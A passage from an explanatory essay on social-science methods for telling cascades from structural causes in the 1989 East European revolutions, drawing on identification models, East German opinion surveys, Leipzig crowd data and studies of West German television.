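A researcher can estimate three numbers from this, the constant and the multipliers on z and Z, but there are four unknowns, k, c, d and J. In a country where k = 2, c = 1, d = 0 and J = 0.5, people influence each other strongly and the town's circumstances have no direct effect. The reduced form is a = 4 + z + Z + e. In a country where k = 4, c = 1, d = 1 and J = 0, nobody influences anybody, but the reduced form is the same. Even after surveying every inhabitant of both countries, a researcher could not tell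 which was which.

An intervention would affect the two countries differently. If fear of the police directly reduced everyone's participation by one unit, average participation would fall by one unit in the country where people do not influence each other. It would fall by two units in the other country, because people would also respond to their neighbours staying at home.

Shared circumstances that nobody measured add to the problem. Let S be the direct effect of such a circumstance, for example a rumour that the local garrison will not shoot. It enters the first equation as + S and the reduced form as + S/(1 − J). A rumour with S = 10 in a town where people do not influence each other (J = 0) has the same total effect as a rumour with S = 5 in a town where J = 0.5. The disagreement about Gorbachev is similar. One side thinks his change of policy was a large shock, and the other thinks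 it was a smaller shock that imitation amplified.

The equation assumes that people respond to what others are doing at the same time, whereas in Granovetter's model they respond to the previous round. Blume and colleagues show that replacing A with last week's average breaks the exact dependence of A on Z. Their version requires the unexplained factors in one week to be unrelated to those in the next. That is hard to believe for the autumn of 1989, because a concession made one week was usually still in force the week after. Last week's turnout would then predict this week's even if nobody had noticed how many people turned out last week.

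Manski's working paper also raises a more basic problem, that researchers seldom know whom people compare themselves with. A worker in Leipzig might have been watching his workmates, the whole city, or the Poles. Manski shows that researchers who don't know the comparison group cannot use data on behaviour to identify it, or to establish whether influence exists at all. Suppose a researcher assumes that people follow others of the same age, trade and town, and the data record only those characteristics. The group average will then predict each person's behaviour as well as anything in the data can, so the hypothesis of influence will fit whether or not it is true.

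Manski thought this was why economists, who tended to doubt social influence, and sociologists, who tended to assume it, had kept disagreeing. It could also explain why the two schools on 1989 still disagree.

### When the choice is yes or no

People either march or stay at home, so a straight-line equation is a poor description of protest. Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions*, model yes-or-no choices with logistic functions, which are S-shaped curves that keep every probability between 0 and 1. In a simple version, if a share p of the town is expected to march, the probability that a given person marches is

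1 / (1 + e^−(h + Jp)),

where h is the pull of the person's circumstances, J is again influence, and e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The town is at rest when this probability equals p.

When influence is strong enough, turnout in a town can settle at more than one level. In this version of the model, that requires J to be above 4. With h = −3 and J = 6, for instance, turnout can settle at 7% or 93%, with a tipping point at 50%. Two towns with identical circumstances could therefore have very different turnouts. Measured circumstances alone cannot produce this pattern, so the model gives researchers something new to look for.

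The S-shaped curve also helps with the reflection problem. The straight-line model fails because A is an exact linear function of Z, which isn't true on the curve. Blume and colleagues show that a researcher can then separate influence from circumstances in principle, but only if the researcher already knows the curve's shape. They warn that the estimates may still be very imprecise, since average behaviour remains closely related to average circumstances.

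This model also fails when the people in a town share circumstances that nobody recorded. If turnout is 7% in one town and 93% in its apparent twin, the cause may be a tipping point, or it may be an unrecorded difference between the towns, such as a police chief known for brutality. With J = 0, values of h of about −2.6 in one town and 2.6 in the other give the same turnouts. Blume and colleagues cite a later proof by Brock and Durlauf that the difficulty is general. Without further assumptions, a model with one set of hidden group factors can always be replaced by another that fits the observations equally well.

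### Friends who think alike

Data on individual friendships might do better than town averages, but they can still fit both explanations. If people whose friends marched last week are likelier to march this week, influence need not be the reason. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, give the example of two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both like taking risks, or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is safer than staying.

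Homophily is the tendency of similar people to become friends. Shalizi and Thomas assume that some unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave. Joey's jumping is then evidence that he has the trait, and therefore that his friend Ian has it too. The trait makes people more likely to jump, so Joey's behaviour yesterday predicts Ian's today, even if Ian never saw Joey jump.

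The link remains even if researchers account for Ian's own past behaviour, add a third friend or assume straight-line relationships. It goes away only if researchers can observe the part of the trait that affects behaviour or the part that affects friendship. One study they discuss matched users of an online service on 46 recorded characteristics, and they point out that any unrecorded similarity would still have counted as influence.

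This objection is unusually strong in the case of a communist dictatorship. The most obvious unrecorded trait is Kuran's private preference, which a researcher would most need to know and is least likely to have data on. People probably revealed it to close friends, and it seems likely that they chose those friends partly because of it.

Friends also tend to live and work in the same places. If two friends work at a factory that closes, both may march because of the closure, even if neither influenced the other. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats this environmental confounding as a separate problem from homophily and describes both as nearly ubiquitous in studies of social networks.

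Imitation can also produce what looks like evidence of structural causes. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network in which a trait affected people's friendships but not their choices. When the choices spread by imitation, the trait came to predict them strongly, because similar people were copying each other. Heavier protest in polluted industrial towns, for example, would look like evidence of a structural cause, but it could also arise if workers in such towns mostly knew each other and one group happened to start protesting.

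### Six collapses and one Soviet withdrawal

At the level of whole countries there are only six cases, and they are not independent. All six governments lost the Soviet guarantee at about the same time, so comparing them reveals little about how much the guarantee mattered. Under a standard statistical formula, n equally correlated cases are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two. Six countries are therefore equivalent to 1.7 independent cases if the correlation is 0.5, and to 1.2 if it is 0.8. Nobody knows the right figure for 1989, but it is hard to argue that it was low. Researchers also cannot simply correct for the correlation, because if the cascade explanation is right, the correlation comes partly from countries influencing each other.

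The six governments are also a biased sample, since people study them because they collapsed. All six had failing economies, but this is evidence for economic failure as a cause of collapse only if failing economies were less common among governments that survived, and Cuba and North Korea survived with failing economies.

The six collapses need to be compared with the five surviving communist states: China, Vietnam, Laos, North Korea and Cuba. China is the most instructive because it had enormous protests in the same year. Its army killed demonstrators in Beijing on the night of 3–4 June, a few hours before Poland voted. Those who favour structural causes can point out that the Chinese party had never depended on Soviet troops and still had an army that would obey it, while those who favour cascades can reply that the shooting made joining more dangerous and broke up a crowd that was still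 growing. China's survival fits both accounts, and the survivors differ from the six in too many ways for a clean comparison. Most were poorer and more rural, and several of the ruling parties had won power in their own wars.

Earlier revolts in the same countries are a better comparison in some respects. Soviet troops put down uprisings in East Germany in 1953 and Hungary in 1956, and ended the Czechoslovak reforms in 1968. Comparing each country in those years with itself in 1989 shows what happened with and without the Soviet guarantee. The comparison suggests that the guarantee did a lot to keep governments in power, which Chirot and Goodwin would both accept. But it does little to show whether the crowds of 1989 grew by imitation, and much besides Soviet policy had changed by then.

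Selection affects the crowds as well as the countries. Historians write about marches that grew. A march of forty people that the police broke up in ten minutes leaves at most a file in an archive. But a researcher would need failed marches like that to estimate a tipping point, because if every recorded march grew, nobody can tell how large one had to be at the start.

### What more data would change

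Better records of the same kind would reduce several of these obstacles. Counts of small protests before the big ones would help separate drift from a spark. Observing the same people frequently would narrow the ranges in which their thresholds lie, though Berry and Cameron's proof means some would stay wide. Police files on failed protests would reduce the bias towards crowds that grew. Much of this material may exist, since secret police forces kept detailed records.

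Even a perfect survey of an unlimited number of people would not solve the reflection problem, or the problems of hidden shocks and hidden similarity between friends. More respondents would make the reduced-form estimates more precise, but no easier to split into influence and circumstances. To separate the two, a researcher needs a different kind of information, such as something that affected some people's turnout and could affect their neighbours only through that turnout.

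The number of communist governments that the Soviet Union stopped protecting in the late 1980s is fixed. Later revolutions elsewhere can show how often cascades happen in general, but applying that frequency to 1989 means assuming that the cases are alike.

Private opinion falls between these groups. It is a hidden trait that people deliberately concealed in 1989, but it can in principle be measured. Honest answers collected before the protests began would reduce the confounding between friends and show whether people had already turned against their governments.

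## Had private opinion shifted before the protests began?

If structural change lowered people's thresholds, their private opinions should show some of that change before the crowds formed. Researchers in Leipzig surveyed young East Germans for the ruling party, and a Munich firm collected East German opinions for the West German government. Both kept their results secret.

### The Leipzig youth surveys

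The Central Institute for Youth Research gave written questionnaires to pupils, apprentices, young workers and students. Dennhardt's *Soziale Erfahrungen Jugendlicher* (1989) reports on a study from May and June 1988 with about 1,900 respondents, including 444 apprentices and 726 workers and office staff. In the institute's 1989 survey, *Attitude of Young People to Social Questions and the FDJ 1989* (the FDJ was the state youth organisation), researchers even asked how necessary the Berlin Wall was.

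The institute also studied trends in young people's political convictions. Förster and Roski (1985), in *Die Entwicklung ausgewählter ideologischer Überzeugungen Jugendlicher von 1970 bis 1983/84*, traced these over fourteen years. Loyalty fluctuated. Young people's attachment to East Germany was highest in the mid-1970s, more because of economic and sporting success than politics. According to Hofmann, fear of nuclear war in the early 1980s made more of them identify with socialism for a time, because they approved of their government's peace initiatives.

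In late 1988 the institute's director, Walter Friedrich, sent a memo to Egon Krenz, who would replace Honecker eleven months later. In the memo, *Some Reflections on Mental and Cultural Processes in the GDR* (Friedrich 1988), he warned that the country was "at the beginning of a period of cultural upheaval" and wanted the leadership to respond by giving people more freedom. In the German text, which German History in Documents and Images reproduces, he complains that officials embellished reports before passing them upwards. He also suspected that adults had changed as much as the young, or more, but had no exact knowledge of this.

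These questionnaires are hard to interpret because respondents were writing to a state institute and often knew which answer the state wanted. At the end of 1985, East German researchers asked whether the main aim of American policy was to destroy socialism. Among students, 75% were fully convinced that it was, compared with 61% of apprentices and 59% of young people in work. The researchers headed the table "clarity" about the aims of imperialism, so they treated agreement as understanding. Students may have believed the statement more often, or they may have been more careful about their answers, since a university place depended partly on loyalty.

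### What West German visitors heard

In 1968 Herbert Wehner, the West German minister responsible for relations with the East, asked the polling firm Infratest for better information, because events in East Germany had repeatedly surprised his government. Infratest could not interview East Germans at home, so it interviewed West Germans who had just visited them. Holtmann and Köhler (2015) report in *Wiedervereinigung vor dem Mauerfall* that each visitor had spent at least three days in East Germany during the previous two months. The visitors first gave their own impressions and then answered questions on behalf of "Person X", an East German they had talked with at length.

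Infratest carried out about 1,200 interviews a year between 1968 and 1989, about 27,000 in all. It weighted the results by age and sex to match the East German population. The ministry received only a few copies of each report. Researchers rediscovered the full series in a Berlin archive in 2014.

Person X was usually a relative of the visitor and spoke in private rather than to a pollster, so had much less reason to hide an opinion. But visitors may have attributed their own views to Person X. The surveys also could not include East Germans without Western contacts, and they under-represented loyal officials, whom the state barred from such contacts. Infratest therefore advised the ministry to rely only on broad trends. Holtmann and Köhler think the results were fairly realistic, although Köhler ran the programme for many years and is partly judging her own work.

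The historian Gieseke (2015) published many of the yearly figures in *Auf der Suche nach der schweigenden Mehrheit Ost*, and the table gives some of them. The first column of figures comes from people who had visited East Germany before and could compare. The other two show the views they attributed to Person X.

| Year | Visitors who found East Germans less satisfied with politics than before | Person X thought living conditions were bad | Person X thought one had to be "very careful" about what one said or did |
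|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 27% | 16% | 67% |
| 1980 | 45% | 33% | no figure |
| 1983 | 35% | 35% | no figure |
| 1986 | 21% | 24% | 69% |
| 1987 | 19% | 21% | no figure |
| 1988 | 35% | 27% | 66% |
| 1989 | 51% in May, 71% in August | 37% | no figure |

With 1,200 interviews, chance can move a figure near 50% by about three points in either direction, and by more where fewer people had discussed the subject. The changes of 1988 and 1989 in the first column are much too large to be due to chance. But the 1988 figure was no higher than the 1983 figure and lower than the 1980 figure, and neither of those years ended in revolution. The share did not pass its earlier peak until May 1989.

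Opinions about living conditions explain the timing of the protests even less well. The share who thought conditions were bad roughly doubled around 1979, reached 35% in 1983, and then fell for several years. In 1989 it was only two points higher than in 1983. If material discontent had been enough to cause the protests, East Germans would have had almost as much reason to march in 1983.

General attitudes to the political system hardly changed until 1989. Using the same surveys, Holtmann (2015) reports in *Licht im Tunnel* that supporters and committed opponents each made up between 20% and 30% of the population until that year. Most other people were indifferent or had adapted. In 1989 opponents rose to nearly 40% and supporters fell to about 13%.

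A few measures of opinion did change over a longer period. The share of respondents who thought West Germany offered better prospects rose from 53% in 1973 to 81% in 1989. This gives some support to a structural explanation, since people were comparing two economies over sixteen years. Yet the number of people who opposed the system did not visibly change until the last year.

### Czechoslovakia and Hungary

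The evidence from the other countries is much thinner. Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, draws on Jiří Otava's account of opinion research in Czechoslovakia, where the government polled its citizens and kept the findings secret. Every issue of its bulletin reminded pollsters that the contents were "not even for your friends and acquaintances". Kuran also uses survey results for Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Bulgaria that Henry Hart published in 1983 as *The Tables Turned: If East Europeans Could Vote*.

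The Czechoslovak leadership's secrecy suggests it expected the findings to be embarrassing, though it would probably have hidden harmless ones too. Hart's article appeared six years before the revolutions, so at most it can show how unpopular the governments were when it was published. Testing whether opinion shifted before the protests would require polls that repeated the same question in 1987 and 1988.

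### Can anyone tell concealment from contentment?

Writing after the Arab uprisings of 2011, Tom Slee identified a problem with Kuran's theory. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, argues that before an uprising, a nation of people hiding their preferences looks the same as a nation of contented citizens. If so, nobody can diagnose preference falsification until the government has fallen. Slee adds that if observers could tell the two nations apart beforehand, the concept would lose its explanatory power, because people's opinions would no longer be hidden.

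He also thinks the concept tempts writers to read their own views into other people's silence. For example, he says Kuran treated a mistaken opinion poll before Nicaragua's 1990 election as evidence of a decade of oppression.

The Infratest surveys count against the first part of the objection. Official election results in East Germany showed nearly 99% approval, but Infratest found that at most 30% of people supported the system. From 1980 onwards, at least 84% of East Germans in these surveys thought living conditions were better in West Germany. People in Slee's two nations would have given quite different answers to a visiting relative, and the ministry in Bonn had the survey results many years before 1989.

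But the surveys did not show that most East Germans secretly opposed the regime either. Infratest concluded in 1987 that more than half the population behaved opportunistically towards politics and had long since adapted to conditions in the country. Its analysts had the best available data on private opinion, and two years later their conclusion looked badly wrong. A weaker version of Slee's objection therefore still holds. A good survey could distinguish the contented from the discontented, but not people who were resigned from people who would march if enough others did.

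The second part of the objection depends on who can see the difference. In Kuran's theory, East Germans underestimate how discontented other East Germans are, so it does not matter whether a ministry in Bonn knows better. Still, East Germans had some idea of each other's discontent. In 1988, according to the surveys, 75% regularly watched Western television, and people complained to friends and at work. A direct test would have been to ask them what share of their fellow citizens opposed the government and compare their guesses with the truth. Neither survey programme seems to have done this.

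More fundamentally, Slee doubts that there is a fixed private preference to uncover. He quotes Hannah Arendt's remark that in politics obedience and support are the same. One Infratest series gives this doubt some support. Asked which German state distributed incomes more fairly, 27% of East Germans chose their own in 1980, 38% in 1988 and 20% in 1989. If people had merely been concealing a settled view, it is hard to see why their answers, given in private conversation, would have moved towards the government during the 1980s and then reversed within a year. Gieseke's explanation is that the crisis and the opening of the Iron Curtain made people think again about their own chances in the West. If so, some of the opinions people held in 1989 were new.

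### A fall in loyalty or a fall in fear

Even a clear decline in measured loyalty could occur either because people became less loyal or because they became more willing to admit disloyalty, since people may hide their views from pollsters as well as from the police. Suppose half the population is disloyal in both 1987 and 1988, but the share of disloyal people willing to admit it rises from 40% to 70%. Measured disloyalty then rises from 20% to 35%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

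Infratest's question about being careful is the closest available check on whether fear had fallen. If people had become much less afraid, fewer of them should have said that one had to be very careful, but the share barely changed, from 69% in 1986 to 66% in 1988. Falling fear is therefore a poor explanation for anything that happened up to 1988. There is no figure for 1989, when opinion moved most.

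Comparing the two survey programmes also helps separate the causes. Fear should affect what people write on a form for a state institute more than what they tell a relative. If only fear had changed, loyalty should have fallen in the Leipzig surveys and stayed level in the Infratest ones. That was roughly the pattern up to 1988, with Friedrich warning about alienation while Infratest's measure of general attitudes hardly moved. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Leipzig surveyed young people, who may simply have changed their minds first. By August 1989 Infratest's measure had also moved sharply, which a loss of fear towards the authorities would not easily explain.

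Gieseke also reports that in the years before 1989, East Germans began to voice criticism at meetings, and to managers and party secretaries, that they had previously kept for private conversation. The criticism became sharper and more emotional too. East German pollsters and the secret police recorded this change well. Infratest missed it because the visitors it interviewed reported what people said in private, where such complaints were not new.

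People were therefore beginning to say in public more of what they already said at home. Falling thresholds would look similar, although criticising a manager is much less dangerous than marching. This does not show why the thresholds fell. Gorbachev's reforms may have made each person bolder separately, or each open complaint may have encouraged the next, in which case a small cascade had started well before the mass protests.

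### From opinions to thresholds

A survey of private preferences measures only one part of a threshold, because Kuran's model also weighs the loss in reputation. Take someone whose gain in integrity from siding with the opposition is 12 units. Let the loss in reputation be 20 × (1 − 2E), where E is the share of people expected to support the opposition. The loss is 20 when nobody is expected to and disappears when half the population is. This person joins when

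12 > 20 × (1 − 2E),

which means when E is above 20%.

If the person comes to dislike the government more, and the gain in integrity rises to 15, the threshold falls to 12.5%. If the person's opinions stay the same but the government punishes dissent less, so that the 20 becomes 16, the threshold also falls to 12.5%. An opinion poll would detect only the first change. A poll showing growing discontent could also lead a researcher to think a revolt was nearer when it wasn't. If the gain rises to 15 but harsher punishment raises the 20 to 25, the threshold stays at 20%.

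On this reasoning, stable attitudes until 1988 do not show that thresholds were stable. The Soviet withdrawal mainly affected the risk of dissent, which neither programme measured directly. A question about whether one must be careful does not measure whether people expected the army to shoot at a crowd. Nobody asked East Germans how many others would have to march before they would. Later researchers did question Leipzig demonstrators, and a 1990 poll asked East Germans whether they had expected the revolution, but by then everyone knew the outcome.

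The model also assumes that dissent gets safer as the opposition grows, which Slee disputes. He points out that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered, because a government can ignore a small protest but not a huge one. If East Germans thought the same way in early October 1989, some may have become less willing to march as the crowds grew. People's thresholds would then depend on how they expected the government to respond to a large crowd, which questions about loyalty or living standards don't measure.

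### What the surveys support

The surveys moderately support the structural half of the combined account, and their timing fits some structural causes better than others. Private opinion turned against the government before the mass demonstrations. The share of visitors who noticed growing political dissatisfaction rose from 19% in 1987 to 51% in May 1989, and the demonstrations are unlikely to have caused that rise because they had not yet begun. The August figure of 71% is less useful because East Germans were by then leaving through Hungary, and those who stayed may have been reacting to the departures.

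A shift concentrated in the last two years fits Gorbachev's policies and increased travel to the West better than it fits stagnation or debt. From about 1986, many more East Germans were able to visit the West, some for the first time. Several of these changes came close together, so the surveys cannot show which mattered most.

The clearest early shift was among the government's own supporters. Infratest asked which German state had the livelier public participation in political life, an ambiguous question that many people probably took to include official rallies. Among East Germans whom Infratest classed as pro-government, 90% chose East Germany in 1974 and 79% did in 1983. By 1988 only 58% did, and by 1989 fewer than half. The group was small and the exact figures are unreliable, but the fall before 1989 is large. If Goodwin is right that the ruling parties lost the will to use force,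 declining conviction among loyal party members may have mattered as much as what the silent majority thought.

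## What do the East German protest data show about how people joined?

Opinion surveys recorded East Germans' growing dissatisfaction, but not how dissatisfied people came to join the protests. Of the six countries, East Germany has the best evidence on that question. It includes crowd estimates for successive Mondays in Leipzig, a sociologists' survey of the city's residents a year later, and comparisons of towns that differed in their television reception or their contacts with other towns.

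### The crowds in Leipzig

The Monday marches grew out of weekly peace prayers at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig. On 25 September 1989 police blocked the way to the market, so the crowd marched along the ring road instead. About 5,000 people took part and the surprised police did not intervene, according to *September 25, 1989* by Runde Ecke Leipzig, the museum in the city's former secret police headquarters. The museum's *October 2, 1989* and *October 9, 1989* give up to 20,000 marchers a week later, at least 70,000 on 9 October and 120,000 on 16 October. German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* estimates 250,000 for 23 October. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann (1997), dates the peak to 6 November, with more than 300,000.

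The table compares these figures with a population of about 530,000 and applies two of the models from the earlier worked examples.

| Monday in 1989 | Estimated crowd | Share of the city | Share a threshold model predicts from the previous crowd | Safety level a common shock would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 | 1% | none | 15 |
| 2 October | 20,000 | 4% | 6% | 23 |
| 9 October | 70,000 | 13% | 9% | 33 |
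| 16 October | 120,000 | 23% | 24% | 39 |
| 23 October | 250,000 | 47% | 46% | 49 |
| 6 November | 300,000 | 57% | almost 100% | 52 |

The threshold model uses the same bell curve as before, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The mean threshold is 24%, chosen to fit the October crowds. With that one fitted number, the model matches those crowds quite well, but it predicts that nearly the whole city would be marching by 6 November. Assuming that about 40% of residents would never march (small children, the frail, party loyalists) would fix this overestimate. The crowd counts are also rough, and thousands of marchers came from outside Leipzig.

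In the model, calm cannot last when the mean threshold is 24%. If thresholds had been that low for years, the marches would have begun years earlier. The model therefore implies that thresholds had fallen recently, as does the combined view.

A common shock can explain every turnout figure, as it always will. In the invented examples, it could imitate a cascade only if safety rose faster and faster, which looked a little suspicious. To match the real Leipzig figures, safety has to rise by 6 to 10 points a week until late October and then level off, which is a much more ordinary path. The Leipzig figures therefore give less reason to doubt a common shock than the invented ones did.

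Evidence about fear is more useful than the counts. Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025) recounts that people demonstrated on 7 October, the country's fortieth anniversary, and the police used massive violence. Two days later, 8,000 members of the security forces were waiting in Leipzig. The Leipzig crowd grew fourteenfold between 25 September and 9 October, although protest does not seem to have become safer and may have become more dangerous. A common shock that made everyone feel safer does not fit the evidence from those two weeks.

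A common shock that made everyone angrier can explain the growth in protest. Tens of thousands of people had left the country over the summer, and on 3 October the government closed the last border that East Germans could cross freely. People who had planned to leave now had to stay, and those who had meant to stay had lost friends and colleagues. The museum's account connects the exodus with the growth of open protest.

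On 9 October the authorities withdrew the waiting forces because the crowd of 70,000 was so large. On 17 October the party press printed its first report of a Leipzig demonstration, a few neutral lines on page two, and Berliner Zeitung dates the end of serious danger for demonstrators to that day. Fear probably fell across the country within about a week, so later growth in protest could have come from people responding separately to the government's retreat. Someone who first marched in late October may have been reacting only to that retreat. Even then, earlier marchers influenced that person's decision indirectly, because the size of their protest had caused the retreat.

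### What a crowd can teach

A person might care how many others are marching for safety, but also because the crowd gives information about what other people think. In *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann (1994) based her account of the East German revolution on this second reason and applied it to 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, which she grouped into five cycles. Thirteen of the demonstrations took place on consecutive Mondays in the autumn of 1989.

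In Lohmann's account, each East German had some experience of how bad the government was but could not see how many others had the same experience. Marching takes effort and carries risk, so a large turnout is believable evidence that many people have had enough. The marches made some of this information public, and the government was no longer viable. Lohmann calls the process an informational cascade, a term she takes from a 1992 theory of fads by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

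A short calculation with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose an East German thinks there is a 30% chance that most of her compatriots oppose the government. She believes that a march of 5,000 has a 50% chance of happening if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. When 5,000 people march, she should raise her estimate to

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 68%.

If she had thought the march equally likely in both cases, she would have learned nothing from it. A protest therefore has an effect when it differs from what people expected. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of this literature, explains that in Lohmann's model a small protest can set off explosive growth if it is larger than people expected, and a movement can collapse after a large protest that falls only modestly short of expectations.

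Lohmann's model differs from a threshold model based on safety in numbers. Suppose 20,000 people march in each of two towns, but people had expected 5,000 in the first and 50,000 in the second. If safety in numbers is what matters and the towns have the same thresholds, the next march will be the same size in both. In Lohmann's model, it will be larger in the first town and smaller in the second, because people compare turnout with what they expected. The models also differ on whether it matters who marches. In Lohmann's model, people discount activists, who would march against almost any government, and learn most from moderates. If only safety matters, a thousand activists protect a newcomer about as well as a thousand moderates.

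Researchers cannot run the first of these tests on the Leipzig data because nobody asked East Germans in September 1989 how many marchers they expected. They could try to infer expectations from turnout, for example by assuming that people expected last week's crowd to return. But then a surprise would just mean that the crowd had grown since last week, and the claim that surprises produce growth would mean only that growth continues for a while. Anger that built up over several weeks would produce the same pattern.

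Lohmann's model also predicts that marches fade once they have little left to reveal. If the woman in the example is already 95% sure that most people oppose the government, another equally telling march raises that only to 99%. The Monday demonstrations died out slowly, and Lohmann attributes this to their declining informational role. A model of safety in numbers doesn't obviously explain why people would go home once marching is safe. This gives the informational account only a small advantage, because the marchers had also got much of what they wanted. Honecker had gone, the Wall was open and free elections were on the way. The last of the 42 demonstrations were held in 1991, after East Germany had ceased to exist, so they can hardly have revealed much about its government.

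People in Lohmann's model learn about the government from the size of the crowd, but not from the behaviour of the police. Lohmann notes that a more complex model would let them judge how repressive the government was from their encounters with the security forces. In Leipzig on 9 October, demonstrators learned that the forces would not shoot, which may have mattered more than learning that their neighbours were unhappy.

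So her study makes it plausible that turnout informed people, and it offers a reason why the marches both grew and shrank. It does not rule out that people joined because larger crowds were safer, or that anger spread without anyone watching the crowds.

### What residents remembered

People who joined the protests because others had might have been able to say so. In November and December 1990, Karl-Dieter Opp, Peter Voss and Christiane Gern surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 Leipzig residents about the autumn of 1989. They also interviewed 209 members of opposition groups and another 19 residents. Among other things, they asked how people had rated their own chances of changing the country's political and economic situation through various actions.

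Opp and Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, used the survey to test a broad set of incentives for taking part between May and October 1989. The only one that mattered much was political discontent weighted by how much influence people thought they had. Personal networks were the most important setting for bringing people into the demonstrations. The three researchers' 1995 book in English, *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, stresses that the discontent was political rather than economic and that no group organised the gathering of 9 October.

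The weighting is consistent with a cascade. Suppose a person's discontent is 8 out of 10 but he puts his chance of making a difference at only 0.1, for a score of 0.8. If he raises that estimate to 0.5, his score rises to 4 although he is no angrier than before. A growing crowd could have raised his estimate. News that Gorbachev would not rescue Honecker could also have raised it, and the news would have reached everyone at once.

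Other incentives, including the risks people expected from taking part, explained little about who joined, even in a police state. This may be because a survey of individuals can only detect causes that differ between individuals. If fear fell by the same amount for everyone in Leipzig after 9 October, the fall would not show up as a difference between marchers and non-marchers. The result is evidence against the idea that the marchers were simply the people who were least afraid, but it is compatible with a general fall in fear that brought them all out.

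People whose friends took part were more likely to join, which comes closer to supporting the cascade explanation. But the team did not map who had encouraged whom, and friends may have marched together because they already agreed (homophily). The survey is better evidence against the idea that dissident groups directed the marches, because their members recruited few others.

Lohmann's more basic objection is to the survey's timing. Respondents in late 1990 knew the protests had succeeded on a revolutionary scale, and she doubts they would have given the same answers if the protests had failed. She calls the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling". It affects the survey's most important variable, how influential people felt, since someone who helped bring down a government will probably remember having felt influential.

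She also disputes what people's belief in their own influence means. Opp argues that people march because they overestimate the difference they make. Lohmann replies with a small game in which ten people decide whether to revolt, and the revolt succeeds if at least three join. Success is worth 1 to everyone. Each person has a private cost of joining, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and joins if the cost is below a cut-off C. A person's action is decisive only when exactly two of the other nine join, so at an equilibrium the cut-off equals the probability of that happening:

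36 × C² × (1 − C)⁷ = C.

The solutions are C = 0, C = 0.036 and C = 0.282. In two of them, people join a revolt while everyone judges their influence correctly, so a survey in which people said they felt influential would not show that they overestimated their influence. When Lohmann has everyone overestimate their influence by 10%, the highest solution rises to 0.297 but the middle one falls to 0.032. She takes this as evidence that overconfidence does not reliably increase participation.

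That last step damages Opp's argument less than it seems to, because the middle solution behaves like a tipping point. If people expect one another to join with probability 5%, the formula gives each a 6.3% probability of joining, which then climbs towards 28%. If they expect 3%, the probability drops to 2.6% and keeps falling to zero. A lower middle solution means that a smaller beginning is enough, which is roughly what Opp would want.

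The example also shows that a tipping point can exist without safety in numbers, since nobody in Lohmann's game becomes safer as more people join. Proof that the Leipzig crowds had passed a tipping point would therefore not show that people joined because numbers protected them. Lohmann admits that games of this kind become less plausible when hundreds of thousands take part, since each person's chance of being decisive is then tiny.

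### Places without West German television

People elsewhere in the country could have joined because of the Leipzig protests only if they heard about them. The East German media at first ignored the protests and later blamed them on a few thugs. West German television reported them in detail, and most East Germans could watch it. In some areas, chiefly around Dresden in the south-east, the signal was too weak. People there had not chosen to go without, which helps researchers separate the effect of television from differences between people who choose to watch and those who don't. Comparing viewers with non-viewers in the same town would mix the two.

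In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) used the gap in West German television reception to estimate how watching affected support for the East German government, using survey data that the authorities had classified. Their method, instrumental variables, attributes a difference between places to one cause and divides it by how much that cause differed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people watch West German television where the signal is good and 10% where it is poor, and that support for the government is 40% and 36% respectively. The four-point difference in support comes from an 80-point difference in viewing, so the estimated effect of watching is 4 / 0.8, or 5 points. This works only if the areas did not differ in any other way that affected support.

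Kern and Hainmueller found that watching West German television made East Germans happier with their lives and increased their support for the government. They explain that people watched it mainly as entertainment, which made life in a dull and restrictive country easier to bear. This is evidence against the view that television slowly turned viewers against communism by showing them Western prosperity. The study concerns attitudes, however, and people might still have learned from the same broadcasts that a march had succeeded.

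Kern's *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes* (2011) tested whether West German television helped protest spread in East Germany, using survey data and data on where protests happened. The argument, as quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011), is that news of successful protests changed people's view of what was possible. Kern matched counties that had no West German television with similar counties that did, and found no evidence that television affected how fast or how far protest spread. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern's *How did West German TV affect East German protests* used a detailed record of protest events and also did not find that television had mobilised people.

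A null result like this could mean that people did not need news of other protests, which would support the common-shock explanation, but it could also arise in at least three other ways.

Two effects may have cancelled out. If Kern and Hainmueller are right, people without West German television were less content with the government, which should have made them readier to protest. If their discontent raised the weekly chance of a protest as much as the lack of news lowered it, the comparison would show no difference even though news from elsewhere mattered. Matching counties on their economy and population would not remove this problem, because the discontent was itself an effect of the missing television.

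News may also have travelled in other ways, since people in Dresden had Western radio, telephones and trains, and some had relatives in Leipzig. Television can have played little role in the uprising of June 1953, yet 500,000 people took part. Observers on both sides credited RIAS, the American-run radio station in West Berlin, with spreading the protests. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff compared municipalities with stronger and weaker RIAS signals and found no evidence that the broadcasts spread them. Their results suggest that social ties probably did.

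Finally, the television studies test for influence between towns, not for cascades within them. A cascade inside Dresden needs only that people there can see their own streets. East Germany could have had hundreds of separate local cascades, all made possible by the same national events.

The studies weaken the popular story that television pictures of Leipzig brought out the rest of the country. How much they weaken it depends on how precise their estimates are, since a study can miss a real but modest effect. Crabtree and his co-authors say that researchers do not yet have enough evidence to determine whether mass media affect protest in authoritarian countries, and they do not claim that the effect is zero.

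### Pastors and the spread between towns

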